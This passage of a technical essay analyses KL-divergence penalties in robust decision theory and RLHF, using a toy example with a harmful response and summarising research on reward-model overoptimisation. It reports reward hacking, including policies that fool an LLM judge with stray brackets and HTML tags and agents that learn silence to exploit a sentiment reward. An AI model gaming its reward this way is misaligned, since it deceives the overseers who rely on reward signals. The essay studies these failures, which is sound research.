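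The lecture's figures let us work out how plausible these doubts are for the random walk. Consumption grows by 0.495% a quarter on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5%, and there are 235 quarters of data. A coefficient of 50 corresponds to a θ of about 4.1 and an adversary's model in which growth averages 0.37%. That is a shift of 0.245 standard deviations a quarter, which gives a detection error probability of 3%. (The general bound is rather loose here, at 8.6%.) Requiring a detection error probability of 10% would lower the coefficient to about 34 and explain roughly two thirds of the required price of risk. The doubt at a coefficient of 50 is modest, about an eighth of a percentage point of growth per quarter, but almost sixty years of data come fairly close to ruling it out.

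Barillas and colleagues also found that the two models of consumption give virtually identical asset prices when they have the same detection error probability, even though their risk-aversion coefficients differ. This suggests keeping the error probability fixed across models and recalculating θ for each one.

The same calculation can guide the choice of θ in the three-response example, if "right" and "wrong" describe independent prompts whose answers an auditor can check. If the policy always gives C, the adversary with θ = 5 raises the rate of harmful answers from 5% to 20.7%. Twenty checked answers would leave a detection error probability of 13%, and fifty would leave 4%. With θ = 1, the adversary raises the rate to 99.4%. A planner who rejects C at θ = 1 is therefore guarding against a model that a single checked answer would distinguish from the reference belief with an error probability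 below 3%.

In 1952, the statistician Irving Good suggested a less formal test, which Hansen and Sargent (2020) quote in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*. Under this test, a worst-case decision is reasonable only if the worst case itself is believable. Both tests are useful because they make designers look at the adversary's model, which is much easier to judge than θ.

But detection error depends only on past data. If the proxy is accurate on the audited prompts but fails on new kinds of prompt after deployment, even an enormous audit would not remove the doubt about those new prompts, and the calculation would give a θ that is too high.

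### Events that the reference rules out

The adversary can never use a model that allows something q excludes, so if the designers had put the probability of "wrong" at zero, C would be worth 3 at every θ. In the continuous-time models of Hansen and colleagues, the same restriction means that the adversary can change the economy's drift but not its volatility, so the penalty doesn't protect a planner who has underestimated the volatility.

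Hansen and Sargent defend the restriction as deliberate. They want the planner to consider models that are hard to tell apart from q with a finite record, and a wrong volatility would show up almost at once in continuous data. This argument is convincing for quantities that someone measures all the time, but the record contains little evidence about a kind of harm that has never occurred.

The obvious remedy is to give the excluded event a small probability, but this can make the robust value too pessimistic. Suppose that C also has a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster worth −1,000. Its expected utility falls by only 0.001, but its robust value at θ = 5 falls from 2.10 to −931, because the adversary makes the disaster nearly certain at a KL divergence of only 13.8 nats. That worst case fails Good's test, so θ should be higher. Keeping the adversary's probability of disaster down to about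 1% takes a θ of around 110, but at that θ the adversary raises the probability that the proxy is wrong only from 5% to 5.4%, so one coefficient can't express moderate caution about both risks. If utilities have no lower limit, the robust value can be minus infinity for every θ below some threshold, which control theorists call a breakdown point.

Whether the designers assign an event a probability of zero or one in a million thus matters more than any reasonable choice of θ. A safety case that relies on this penalty should list the events to which q assigns zero probability and deal with them another way.

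### Doubt that looks like risk aversion

The equivalence with risk-sensitive control makes it hard to infer doubt about a model from behaviour. Strzalecki notes that when all probabilities are subjective, multiplier preferences produce exactly the same choices as expected utility with a more sharply curved utility function. The QuantEcon lecture on permanent income reproduces a similar result for saving. A consumer who fears that the model is wrong saves more as a precaution, but if she also puts suitably less weight on the future, she spends and invests exactly as much in every period as a consumer who trusts the model.

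Other evidence can separate them. The lecture uses asset prices, which do respond to the consumer's doubts. Strzalecki uses an experiment based on Daniel Ellsberg's two urns. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people prefer to bet on the first. An expected-utility maximiser who sees no reason to favour either colour is indifferent between the urns, however much they dislike risk. With a prize worth 1 and θ = 1, a multiplier decision-maker values the bet on the known urn at 0.50 and the bet on the unknown urn at 0.38. An experimenter can therefore calculate θ from the premium someone would pay to switch to the known urn, after measuring their ordinary risk aversion with separate bets at known odds.

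For a safety guarantee, the ambiguity of motive is mostly harmless. The floor is a property of the plan, so it holds for a system that maximises the expected value of −exp(−u/θ) under q, whether the system doubts q or merely dislikes risk. But the same ambiguity means that cautious behaviour in tests is not evidence that a system represents its own model as fallible, or that it would respond sensibly to learning that the model is wrong.

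The motive matters for deciding what to fix. Barillas and his co-authors point out that if high risk premiums reflect doubt, they measure what people would gain from knowing the right model, and are weak evidence of the gain from smoothing out the fluctuations that the reference model already describes. Similarly, a developer whose system avoids C out of doubt should spend money on checking the proxy.

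### One coefficient for two kinds of doubt

A planner can be unsure which of several models is right, and also suspect that all of them are wrong. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, show that KL divergence splits neatly along this line. Let m stand for the unknown parameters that pick out one model, and y for the outcome. Then

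KL(joint distribution of y and m) = KL(beliefs about m) + average over m of KL(distribution of y given m),

where each divergence is from its reference, and the average uses the adversary's beliefs about m. A single θ charges the same price for both parts. That sounds neutral, but over short periods it isn't. Hansen and Miao consider an interval of length ε in which the parameters determine the average growth rate. Changing beliefs about m alters expected utility by an amount proportional to ε, while the KL cost of the change stays the same however short the interval is. As ε shrinks, the adversary stops bothering with the parameters and puts all its effort into the distribution of outcomes. The planner appears to be robust to both kinds of error and in fact guards against only one. Hansen and Miao's remedy is a separate coefficient for beliefs about m that shrinks in proportion to ε.

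Hansen and Sargent now take the same view of their own earlier work. In *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, they say that they used to group specific rival models with the vast number of unnamed models near the reference. They now distinguish risk within a model, ambiguity about which model is best, and the suspicion that every model on the list is misspecified. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, they go further and argue that the axioms published by Maccheroni and his co-authors and by Strzalecki do not capture Hansen and Sargent's original concern. If the states in those axioms are the parameters of statistical models, the axioms describe doubt about the weights on a list of models and take each model on the list as correct. Hansen and Sargent propose two coefficients and suggest varying both to see which worst cases emerge.

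The three-response example contains both kinds of doubt if the harm from C is also uncertain. Suppose C is worth −1 or −9 with equal probability when the proxy is wrong, so its average value in that case is still −5.

| What the adversary may distort | Robust value of always C |
|---|---|
| Only the chance that the proxy is wrong, at θ = 5 | 2.10 |
| That chance and the size of the harm, both at θ = 5 | 1.76 |
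| That chance at θ = 5, the size of the harm at θ = 1 | 1.21 |

All three rows start from the same reference belief and use θ = 5 for the chance that the proxy is wrong, but the floor under C drops by almost 0.9 between the first row and the last. Readers could not tell from "θ = 5" alone which of the three calculations a report had used.

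## A reference policy: what the RLHF penalty guarantees

A KL penalty around a reference policy limits how far a system's behaviour moves from its starting point. It does not guarantee a minimum level of true utility without further assumptions about how the reward can be wrong. How much it supports a safety argument depends on how much harm a policy can do within a given distance of the reference, and on how far training moves the policy from the reference in practice.

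### The objective and its solution

For each prompt x, RLHF looks for the policy that solves

max over π of { E_π[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π(·|x)‖π0(·|x)) },

where y is a response and r is the proxy reward. This is the maximum form of the variational identity, so the solution is the reference policy tilted towards high proxy reward:

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities to sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same solution by setting the derivative of the objective to zero, which gives log π(y) = log π0(y) + r(y)/β + a constant. Only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt therefore matter. If one response scores a point more than another, training multiplies its odds against the other by exp(1/β). Like θ, β means nothing without the scale of the scores.

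Any policy π other than the tilted policy π* falls short of the optimum by β·KL(π‖π*). *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) therefore describes RLHF as imitation of a fixed target, π*. That target already contains the reward model's errors, so a better optimiser reproduces them more closely.

In the three-response example, the optimal policies are as follows.

| β | Shares of A, B and C | Nats from π0 | Proxy reward | True utility if the proxy is wrong |
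|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0.900, 0.090, 0.010 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.823, 0.136, 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.26 | −0.07 |
| 1 | 0.669, 0.182, 0.149 | 0.333 | 0.63 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.161, 0.119, 0.721 | 2.84 | 2.28 | −3.48 |

At β = 1, the share of B doubles, which is an improvement whether or not the proxy is right. The share of C rises fifteenfold because C has the highest score. The penalty is calculated the same way for both changes, since it depends only on probabilities under π0 and π. If the proxy is wrong about C, true utility falls from 0.04 to −0.56 while the proxy reward rises from 0.12 to 0.63, and the policy's KL divergence from π0 is still only a third of a nat.

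### What a limited divergence rules out

One guarantee is that any action with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, give this as their main reason for preferring KL divergence to total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. They prove that under a limit on total variation, only the actions that maximise the reward gain probability. In the example, the policy at β = 1 has a total variation distance of 0.231 from π0. If a designer instead limited total variation distance to 0.231, the resulting policy would move 0.231 of probability from A to C, raising C's probability to 24% and lowering true utility to −1.12.

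For language models, though, this guarantee rules out almost nothing. They compute token probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero, so the reference policy gives every possible response some probability, however small.

The other guarantee is Pinsker's inequality, which covers events that the reference allows. For every event E,

|π(E) − π0(E)| ≤ √(KL(π‖π0)/2).

At 0.333 nats, no event's probability can shift by more than 0.41. The largest shift in the example is the drop of 0.231 in A. At 2 nats the bound reaches 1, so from there on it no longer limits the shift.

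Even below 2 nats, the bound is too loose for rare events. Grouping responses into "E" and "not E" gives the exact limit on the probability of E. A policy within 0.333 nats of the reference can raise a response's probability from one in a million to 3.5%. A divergence of K nats is enough to make an event with reference probability e^(−K) certain.

Published experiments go well past 2 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. When each individual response is rare, its divergence from the reference is close to log n − (n−1)/n. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) sampled up to n = 60,000, which is about 10 nats, and found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation. Cohen and colleagues trained agents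 with budgets of 10 and 20 nats per conversation.

| Policy | Nats from the reference | Pinsker bound on any shift | Rarest event this divergence could make certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-response example, β = 1 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 1 in 1.4 |
| Best of 20 | 2.0 | none | 1 in 8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 5.9 | none | 1 in 370 |
| Smaller budget of Cohen and colleagues | 10 | none | 1 in 22,000 |
| Larger budget of Cohen and colleagues | 20 | none | 1 in 485 million |

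A reported KL value can also make the divergence look smaller than it is. Some implementations average over tokens, and 0.05 nats per token comes to 25 nats over a 500-token response. Developers usually average over prompts as well, and an average of 0.1 nats is consistent with 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred. Training measures the divergence only on the training prompts, so the figure doesn't limit what the policy does on other kinds of prompt after deployment.

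If rewards are bounded, the optimal policy makes no event more than exp(R/β) times as likely as it is under the reference policy, where R is the gap between the highest and lowest reward. In the example, this limit is e³, or about 20, at β = 1. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a β of 0.1, it is about 22,000.

### Overoptimisation in experiments

The three-response example has a harmful answer built in. To find out how often real reward models fail in this way, Gao and colleagues replaced human judges, who are expensive, with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, and treated its score as true utility. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels and then optimised a language model against each proxy. As the policy moved away from the reference, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy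 score kept rising. Writing d for √KL, they fitted

gold score = d·(a − b·d) for best-of-n,

gold score = d·(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. They chose the best-of-n formula from data up to 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to 10.

The formulas also imply that, with best-of-n, the whole gain in gold score is gone once KL reaches four times its value at the peak. With reinforcement learning, this happens at e² ≈ 7.4 times. Larger proxies and more data gave higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Policy size hardly affected the KL at which the gold score peaked.

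Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in all but one of their reinforcement learning experiments. When they varied it, a higher penalty made training settle sooner, much as stopping early would. It also raised the proxy score at any given distance, but not the gold score, which depended only on how far the policy had moved. If this holds generally, the penalty is a convenient way to limit how far the policy moves, but it doesn't produce better responses at the same distance.

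They warned that the result might be sensitive to training settings, and later work suggests that it is. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports instruction-following experiments in which every run used early stopping. A model with 3 billion parameters still beat reference answers more often with a KL penalty (52.8% of the time) than without one (44.2%). Before reinforcement learning, its win rate was 26.3%.

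*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. When win rates judged by GPT-4 replace gold scores, the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how large a KL budget a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, they prove that

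gain in gold reward ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with K follows from the variational identity, which limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t; the best choice of t gives σ√(2K). The other part means that a budget much larger than the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons buys nothing. Ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 more nats.

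The experiments used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew roughly as √(log M), both for best-of-n and for exponential tilting of a pool of 8,192 sampled responses. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, so the data don't distinguish between those two, but they do rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The pool of 8,192 responses also caps the divergence at log 8,192 = 9.0 nats. The theoretical ceiling limits how much true utility can rise, not how far it can fall, so a developer who keeps K below log(pM) avoids wasted optimisation but has no assurance that true utility stays above its starting value.

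### Rewards with extreme errors

The gold-model experiments show a gradual decline. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the case where a reward model can make enormous errors. They treat the proxy reward as the sum of true utility and an error, and call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if proxy rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, then for any target reward, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

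Suppose a reward above t has probability 1/t² under the reference policy and 5/t under the new policy. The new policy's average reward is then higher by about 5 or more, while its KL divergence from the reference is 0.04 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.00007 nats at t = 1,000,000. With a heavy tail, the penalised objective therefore has no maximum at any β. If the reference probability were e^(−t) instead, the divergence would be about 5 nats at either value of t.

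If true utility is light-tailed, a policy very close to the reference has almost the same true utility. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the designers gain nothing. The word "catastrophic" in the paper's title refers to this complete loss of benefit. The theorem does not show that true utility falls far below its starting value.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if utility and error are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then the true utility of the optimal policy grows without limit as β falls to zero. Under those assumptions, a weaker penalty is better. But the result depends heavily on independence. In the three-response example, every reward is bounded and therefore light-tailed, yet lowering β makes the policy steadily worse if the proxy is wrong. The proxy overrates C, the response with the lowest true utility, by 8 points and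 the other two by none, so error and utility are not independent. Kwa and colleagues concede that real errors probably violate the independence assumption too.

To see which case applies in practice, they tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails, but its scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for strings with unusually high scores. The best scored 2.24, compared with a typical 0.33, but it was so improbable under the chat model that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. For these models, heavy tails did not seem to offer a way to gain much reward with little KL divergence. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, and neither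 test covers the reward models in use today.

The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, and training may never find them. A bounded reward rules them out, but it does not prevent the problem in the example, which an ordinary error of 8 points was enough to cause.

### When the reference policy is an imitation

Developers usually want their system to stay close to people whose conduct they trust, but the reference policy is a model trained to imitate such people. Cohen and colleagues show that a system can stay close to this model without staying close to the people. Suppose the human demonstrators in the three-response example never give C, and choose A ten times as often as B. The reference policy is then an excellent imitation by the usual measure, since the demonstrators' KL divergence from it is only 0.01 nats. The policy trained with β = 1 is 0.333 nats from the reference,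 but its divergence from the demonstrators is infinite because it sometimes gives C.

Training an imitator keeps KL(demonstrator‖imitator) small. KL in this direction barely penalises the imitator for giving a little probability to things the demonstrator would never do, and reinforcement learning can then increase that probability.

Their main theorem concerns new situations and assumes an ideal imitator, which gives weight to every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrator behaves, with more weight on shorter programs. For each hypothesis there is another that agrees with it until some event occurs and then switches to maximising the reward. If the event has never happened, the data fit both equally well. The second program is longer only by the code needed to describe the event, the reward and the level of reward to aim for. If that takes 20 bits, the imitator gives the switch about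 a millionth of the weight it gives the original hypothesis, so the agent can make the switch with a KL divergence of about 14 nats. After that it can follow a near-optimal policy for the reward without adding to the divergence.

The bound does not depend on how safely the demonstrators behaved. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They therefore do not propose a larger dataset as the remedy for an agent whose reward should not be maximised.

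No real language model is an ideal imitator of this kind, so the paper also reports an experiment. An agent based on Mixtral, an open language model, played a teacher in conversations of 256 tokens, and the unmodified Mixtral played the student. The agent was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. A purpose-built architecture held total divergence from the unmodified model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The agents learned to say nothing. An empty student reply counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, and once the conversation had fallen into a pattern of silence, continuing it added almost no divergence.

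In transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5 preferred the unmodified model to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. A budget of 10 nats over 256 tokens is only 0.04 nats per token, which sounds strict. Longer conversations with the same total budget had a lower budget per token, but the silences were at least as frequent. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total KL divergence.

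The experiment is small, with six agents and a single reward, and silence is an easy behaviour to fall into. It doesn't test the theorem's assumption that reward-maximising policies are generally simple. But it shows that a short run of improbable tokens can lock a model into behaviour that its training data would almost never contain.

Cohen and colleagues propose a cautious imitator as the reference policy instead. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the demonstrator assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks a person for help. If the true demonstrator is among those hypotheses, a policy's divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so a limit on the former also applies to the latter. Under such a limit, the policy can't do anything the demonstrator would never do. Nobody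 knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model.

### Penalising the states a policy visits

For systems that act over many steps, the usual penalty has a further weakness, because it compares the actions that two policies choose in the same state. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of a controller that administers insulin. A policy that gives slightly less than the reference in each state is close to it in actions, but over time the patient's glucose drifts to dangerous levels. They propose to compare occupancy measures instead, that is, how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. They also replace KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence,

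χ²(π‖π0) = E_π[π/π0] − 1.

Chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL when a policy moves probability onto rare events. Moving all probability onto a one-in-a-million outcome gives a KL of 13.8 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 999,999. If an event has probability p under the reference, its probability can shift by at most √(χ²·p·(1−p)). At β = 1 in the example, χ² is 2.09, which limits the rise in C to 0.144, just above the actual 0.139. A limit on χ² also rules out Kwa and colleagues' construction whenever the reward has finite variance, because the expected reward can then rise by at most the reward's standard deviation times √χ².

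Laidlaw and colleagues start from the correlation ρ between the proxy and true rewards under the reference policy. If ρ is positive, they prove that

(gain in true reward)/σ_true ≥ (1/ρ)·[ (gain in proxy reward)/σ_proxy − √((1−ρ²)·χ²) ],

where each σ is a standard deviation under the reference policy. The better the proxy tracks the truth, the less the divergence subtracts.

If the proxy is always wrong about C, ρ is −0.27 in the example and the theorem does not apply. If the proxy is wrong about C on only 5% of prompts, as q suggests, ρ is 0.91 and the theorem guarantees that the policy with β = 1 gains at least 0.30 in true utility. It actually gains 0.45. But someone has to estimate ρ from the reference policy's responses, and only about one in 2,000 of those is a harmful C. An audit of 500 responses would contain no harmful C 78% of the time, in which case the estimated correlation would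 be 1 and the formula would recommend no penalty.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on a flawed proxy in five test environments and measured the true reward. The table gives medians over five runs, each with the best coefficient found. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on states and actions | χ² on states and actions |
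|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Small gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as on actions | 16.94 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse seen without one. For glucose control, nearly all the improvement came from penalising states. Chi-squared beat KL by a wide margin only in the gridworld. In RLHF on single responses, penalising states adds nothing, because the only state is the prompt. Chi-squared led KL by 0.13 in that setting, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. The case for penalising states is therefore strongest for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated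 Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition with methods from robust optimisation.

### Which training recipes still use the penalty

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues described all leading language models as trained with a KL penalty towards a base policy. Published recipes from 2025 and 2026 no longer fit that description. Much of today's reinforcement learning uses problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and several developers have dropped the penalty when training on these problems.

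*DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, leaves out the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning may have to move far from its starting point. To avoid the exploitation of reward models, its reward comes from a rule that compares the final answer with the correct one. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the GLM-4.5 and OLMo teams also dropped the penalty for rule-based rewards. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) leaves it out because two GPUs did not have enough memory for both the policy and the reference model.

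Experiments in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* support the distinction between kinds of reward. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics problems after training, with answers judged by either a rule or another language model.

| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
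| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

When a rule supplied the reward, the penalty lowered accuracy or made no difference. When a judge supplied it, the larger model collapsed without the penalty, and the researchers saw models adding stray brackets and HTML tags that fooled the judge. Rule-based rewards also fail, but less severely. In another run without a penalty, a model kept improving on the easiest questions after step 250 but got worse on the harder ones.

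Other developers keep the penalty but vary its strength. DeepSeek trained *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage. It used rule-based rewards for the first two and a reward model for general tasks. DeepSeek reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. A model described as trained with a KL penalty may therefore have had no penalty during much of its training.

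Smaller applied projects tend to keep the reference policy frozen, as in the original method. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to review scientific papers, uses a KL coefficient of 0.1 to prevent overoptimisation and preserve the model's basic abilities. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for catalyst research, adds the penalty to prevent degraded language, format drift and outputs that exploit the reward.

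These systems penalise an estimate of the divergence. Standard RLHF subtracts it from the reward, as Lambert explains, whereas GRPO adds it to the training loss. GRPO is a common method that scores each response against others to the same prompt. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares the usual estimators. The simplest is the token-by-token log-ratio. Another, which DeepSeek used in earlier work, adds a correction that keeps every term positive. Both give the right KL value on average if the samples come from the current policy. In practice the samples come from a slightly older one, and DeepSeek found that the second estimator then produces erratic updates for tokens that are much less likely under the current policy than under the reference. *DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects for this by reweighting each sample.

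A third group of recipes changes the reference during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty because it stabilises training and preserves variety in the outputs. As the policy drifts, however, the penalty comes to dominate the loss and learning slows, so the developers periodically reset the reference to the current policy. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that training against a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps. From a safety point of view, that stall is the intended effect, because the penalty is there to limit how far the policy moves from the reference. Each reset returns the measured divergence to zero without bringing the policy any closer to its starting point.

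Some methods move the reference at every iteration. The baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalises departure from the policy that generated the latest batch of samples, and without this term its error grew during training when rewards were sparse. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists the Kimi models among those that kept a KL penalty for stability. But *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) writes the Kimi loss with the current policy as the reference, so the penalty limits the size of each step but not the total distance moved. With a moving reference, events with zero probability stay at zero, but the Pinsker bound applies to only one step at a time.

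The same is true of clipping, which *DAPO* and many other recipes use to keep updates small. *DAPO* stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it is 28% above its value in the latest batch. A one-token response that starts at 1% and rises by the full 28% with each batch would be close to certain after 19 batches.

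## A reference reward: what must be specified before a penalty makes sense

Beliefs and policies are probability distributions, so designers can apply a KL penalty to either directly. A reward function's values can be negative and need not add up to one, so "the KL divergence from the reference reward" has no meaning by itself. In the three-response example, the proxy gives A, B and C the scores 0, 1 and 3, and the alternative gives them 0, 1 and −5. The difference between those two lists can't be measured in nats until someone specifies a distribution.

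Researchers have supplied one in three ways, and a fourth approach does without KL.

| What the designers add | What limits the adversary | What the result guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| A belief over reward functions | A price per nat of distance from that belief | A floor on expected reward, which falls by θ per nat |
| Preference data | A price for fitting the data badly | A limit on the shortfall against policies that the data cover |
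| The policy that each reward induces | Nats between the induced policies | A limit on the change in behaviour, not in reward |
| A distance between reward functions | A fixed radius | A worst case over every reward within the radius |

### A belief over reward functions

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the reward model's single score for a response with a probability distribution p over its possible scores. The distribution can come from an ensemble (several reward models trained separately) or from one model that outputs a mean and a variance. An adversary may substitute another distribution Q at a price of θ per nat, which gives the response an effective reward of

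r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + θ·KL(Q‖p) } = −θ log E_p[exp(−r/θ)].

This is the Hansen–Sargent penalty applied to an unknown reward, so the adversary's Q is again an exponential tilt, which here shifts p towards low scores. The designers train the policy on r̃ instead of the proxy, with the usual penalty around π0. For any real distribution Q of a response's reward, the mean reward is at least r̃ − θ·KL(Q‖p).

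As with utilities, normally distributed scores with mean μ and variance σ² give exactly μ − σ²/(2θ). For other distributions, these are the first two terms of a series. The next term is κ₃/(6θ²), where κ₃ is the third central moment, which is negative when the rare errors are on the low side.

Hahami and colleagues show that three familiar rules for combining an ensemble's scores are special cases. The table applies each rule to response C under the designers' belief q.

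| Rule | When it equals the effective reward | Value of C |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | θ → ∞ | 2.60 |
| Lowest score | θ → 0 | −5 |
| Average minus variance/(2θ) | Normally distributed scores | 1.08 at θ = 1 |
| Exact formula | Always | −2.01 at θ = 1 |

At θ = 1 the variance rule still ranks C above B, which is worth 1, while the exact formula puts C far below B. At θ = 0.1 the variance rule gives C a value of −12.6, which is too low, since no reward function under consideration scores it below −5. Hahami and colleagues show the same overshoot for an ensemble of ten in which eight models rate a response highly and two flag it. They still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because higher moments are too hard to estimate from a handful of scores. With five models, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

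For rare, severe errors, the bigger problem is that every model in the ensemble may miss the harm. If each of five models independently had a 5% chance of recognising the harm in C, all five would miss it 77% of the time, and every rule in the table would then return 3. Hahami and colleagues concede that the effective reward is only as informative as p, and they offer a derivation but no experiment. Ordinary reward models don't supply p, and the usual training loss treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label. Hahami and colleagues suggest training on graded confidence instead.

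The sign of the tilt also needs checking. The same paper derives an optimistic effective reward, θ log E_p[exp(r/θ)], from a Bayesian argument that treats high reward as evidence that a response is optimal. At θ = 1 it gives C a value of 2.95, above C's average score. Training can therefore "account for reward uncertainty" and still favor responses whose reward is uncertain.

### Whether the adversary sees the response

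Hahami and colleagues let the adversary distort each response's reward separately. At θ = 1 that makes A worth 0, B worth 1 and C worth −2.01, and any mixed policy is worth the average of its parts. The best policy without a penalty around π0 always gives B and never uses C. (With such a penalty at β = 1, C keeps a share of 0.12%.)

The belief q, however, concerns whole reward functions, and an adversary who distorts q has to choose one distortion for the entire policy. In that game, as the randomised planner showed earlier, the best policy gives C about 23% of the time and B otherwise. The two values of a policy π are

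joint: min over p of { Σ_y π(y)·E_p[r(y)] + θ·KL(p‖q) },

separate: Σ_y π(y) · min over p of { E_p[r(y)] + θ·KL(p‖q) }.

The separate adversary could always use the same p for every response, so the separate value is never higher than the joint one. For the mixture with 23% C, the separate value is 0.31 and the joint value is 1.23. Against that mixture, the joint adversary raises the probability of "wrong" from 5% to 25%, where B and C are equally good. The separate adversary doesn't change the belief when the policy draws B, but raises the probability of "wrong" to 99.4% when the policy draws C.

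*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) illustrates the reason with a small decision problem. One action leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, and a second action reverses those probabilities. Suppose an adversary can set p to any value from 0 to 1. If the agent always takes the same action, the adversary can make the bad state certain. An agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin reaches the good state half the time whatever p is, provided the adversary sets p before the coin lands.

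Researchers on robust planning call uncertainty "rectangular" when the adversary can distort each part of the problem independently. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) explains that randomising doesn't improve the worst case if the adversary distorts every state and action separately, but it can if the adversary distorts all the actions in a state together. Economists make the same point in terms of timing. In *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025), tossing a coin after the uncertainty resolves can hedge against it, but tossing the coin beforehand leaves the decision-maker with one uncertain plan or the other.

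In *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (2023), Gadot, Derman and colleagues argue that researchers assume rectangularity only to make the computation tractable, and that it can produce needless caution, such as a self-driving car that never approaches its destination. They have a point about realism, since the true reward of C doesn't change because a model outputs C. But the joint game hedges only on average. If the proxy is wrong, the policy with 23% C has an expected utility of −0.38 and does harm on nearly a quarter of prompts. Where a single C would be unacceptable, separate distortion is closer to what the designers want, even if it misdescribes the uncertainty. If a safety case reports only q and θ = 1, readers can't tell whether C is absent or 23 times as common as before training.

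### Fit to preference data

Designers rarely have a believable probability for each candidate reward function, but they do have preference data, so they could use the reward that fits the data best.

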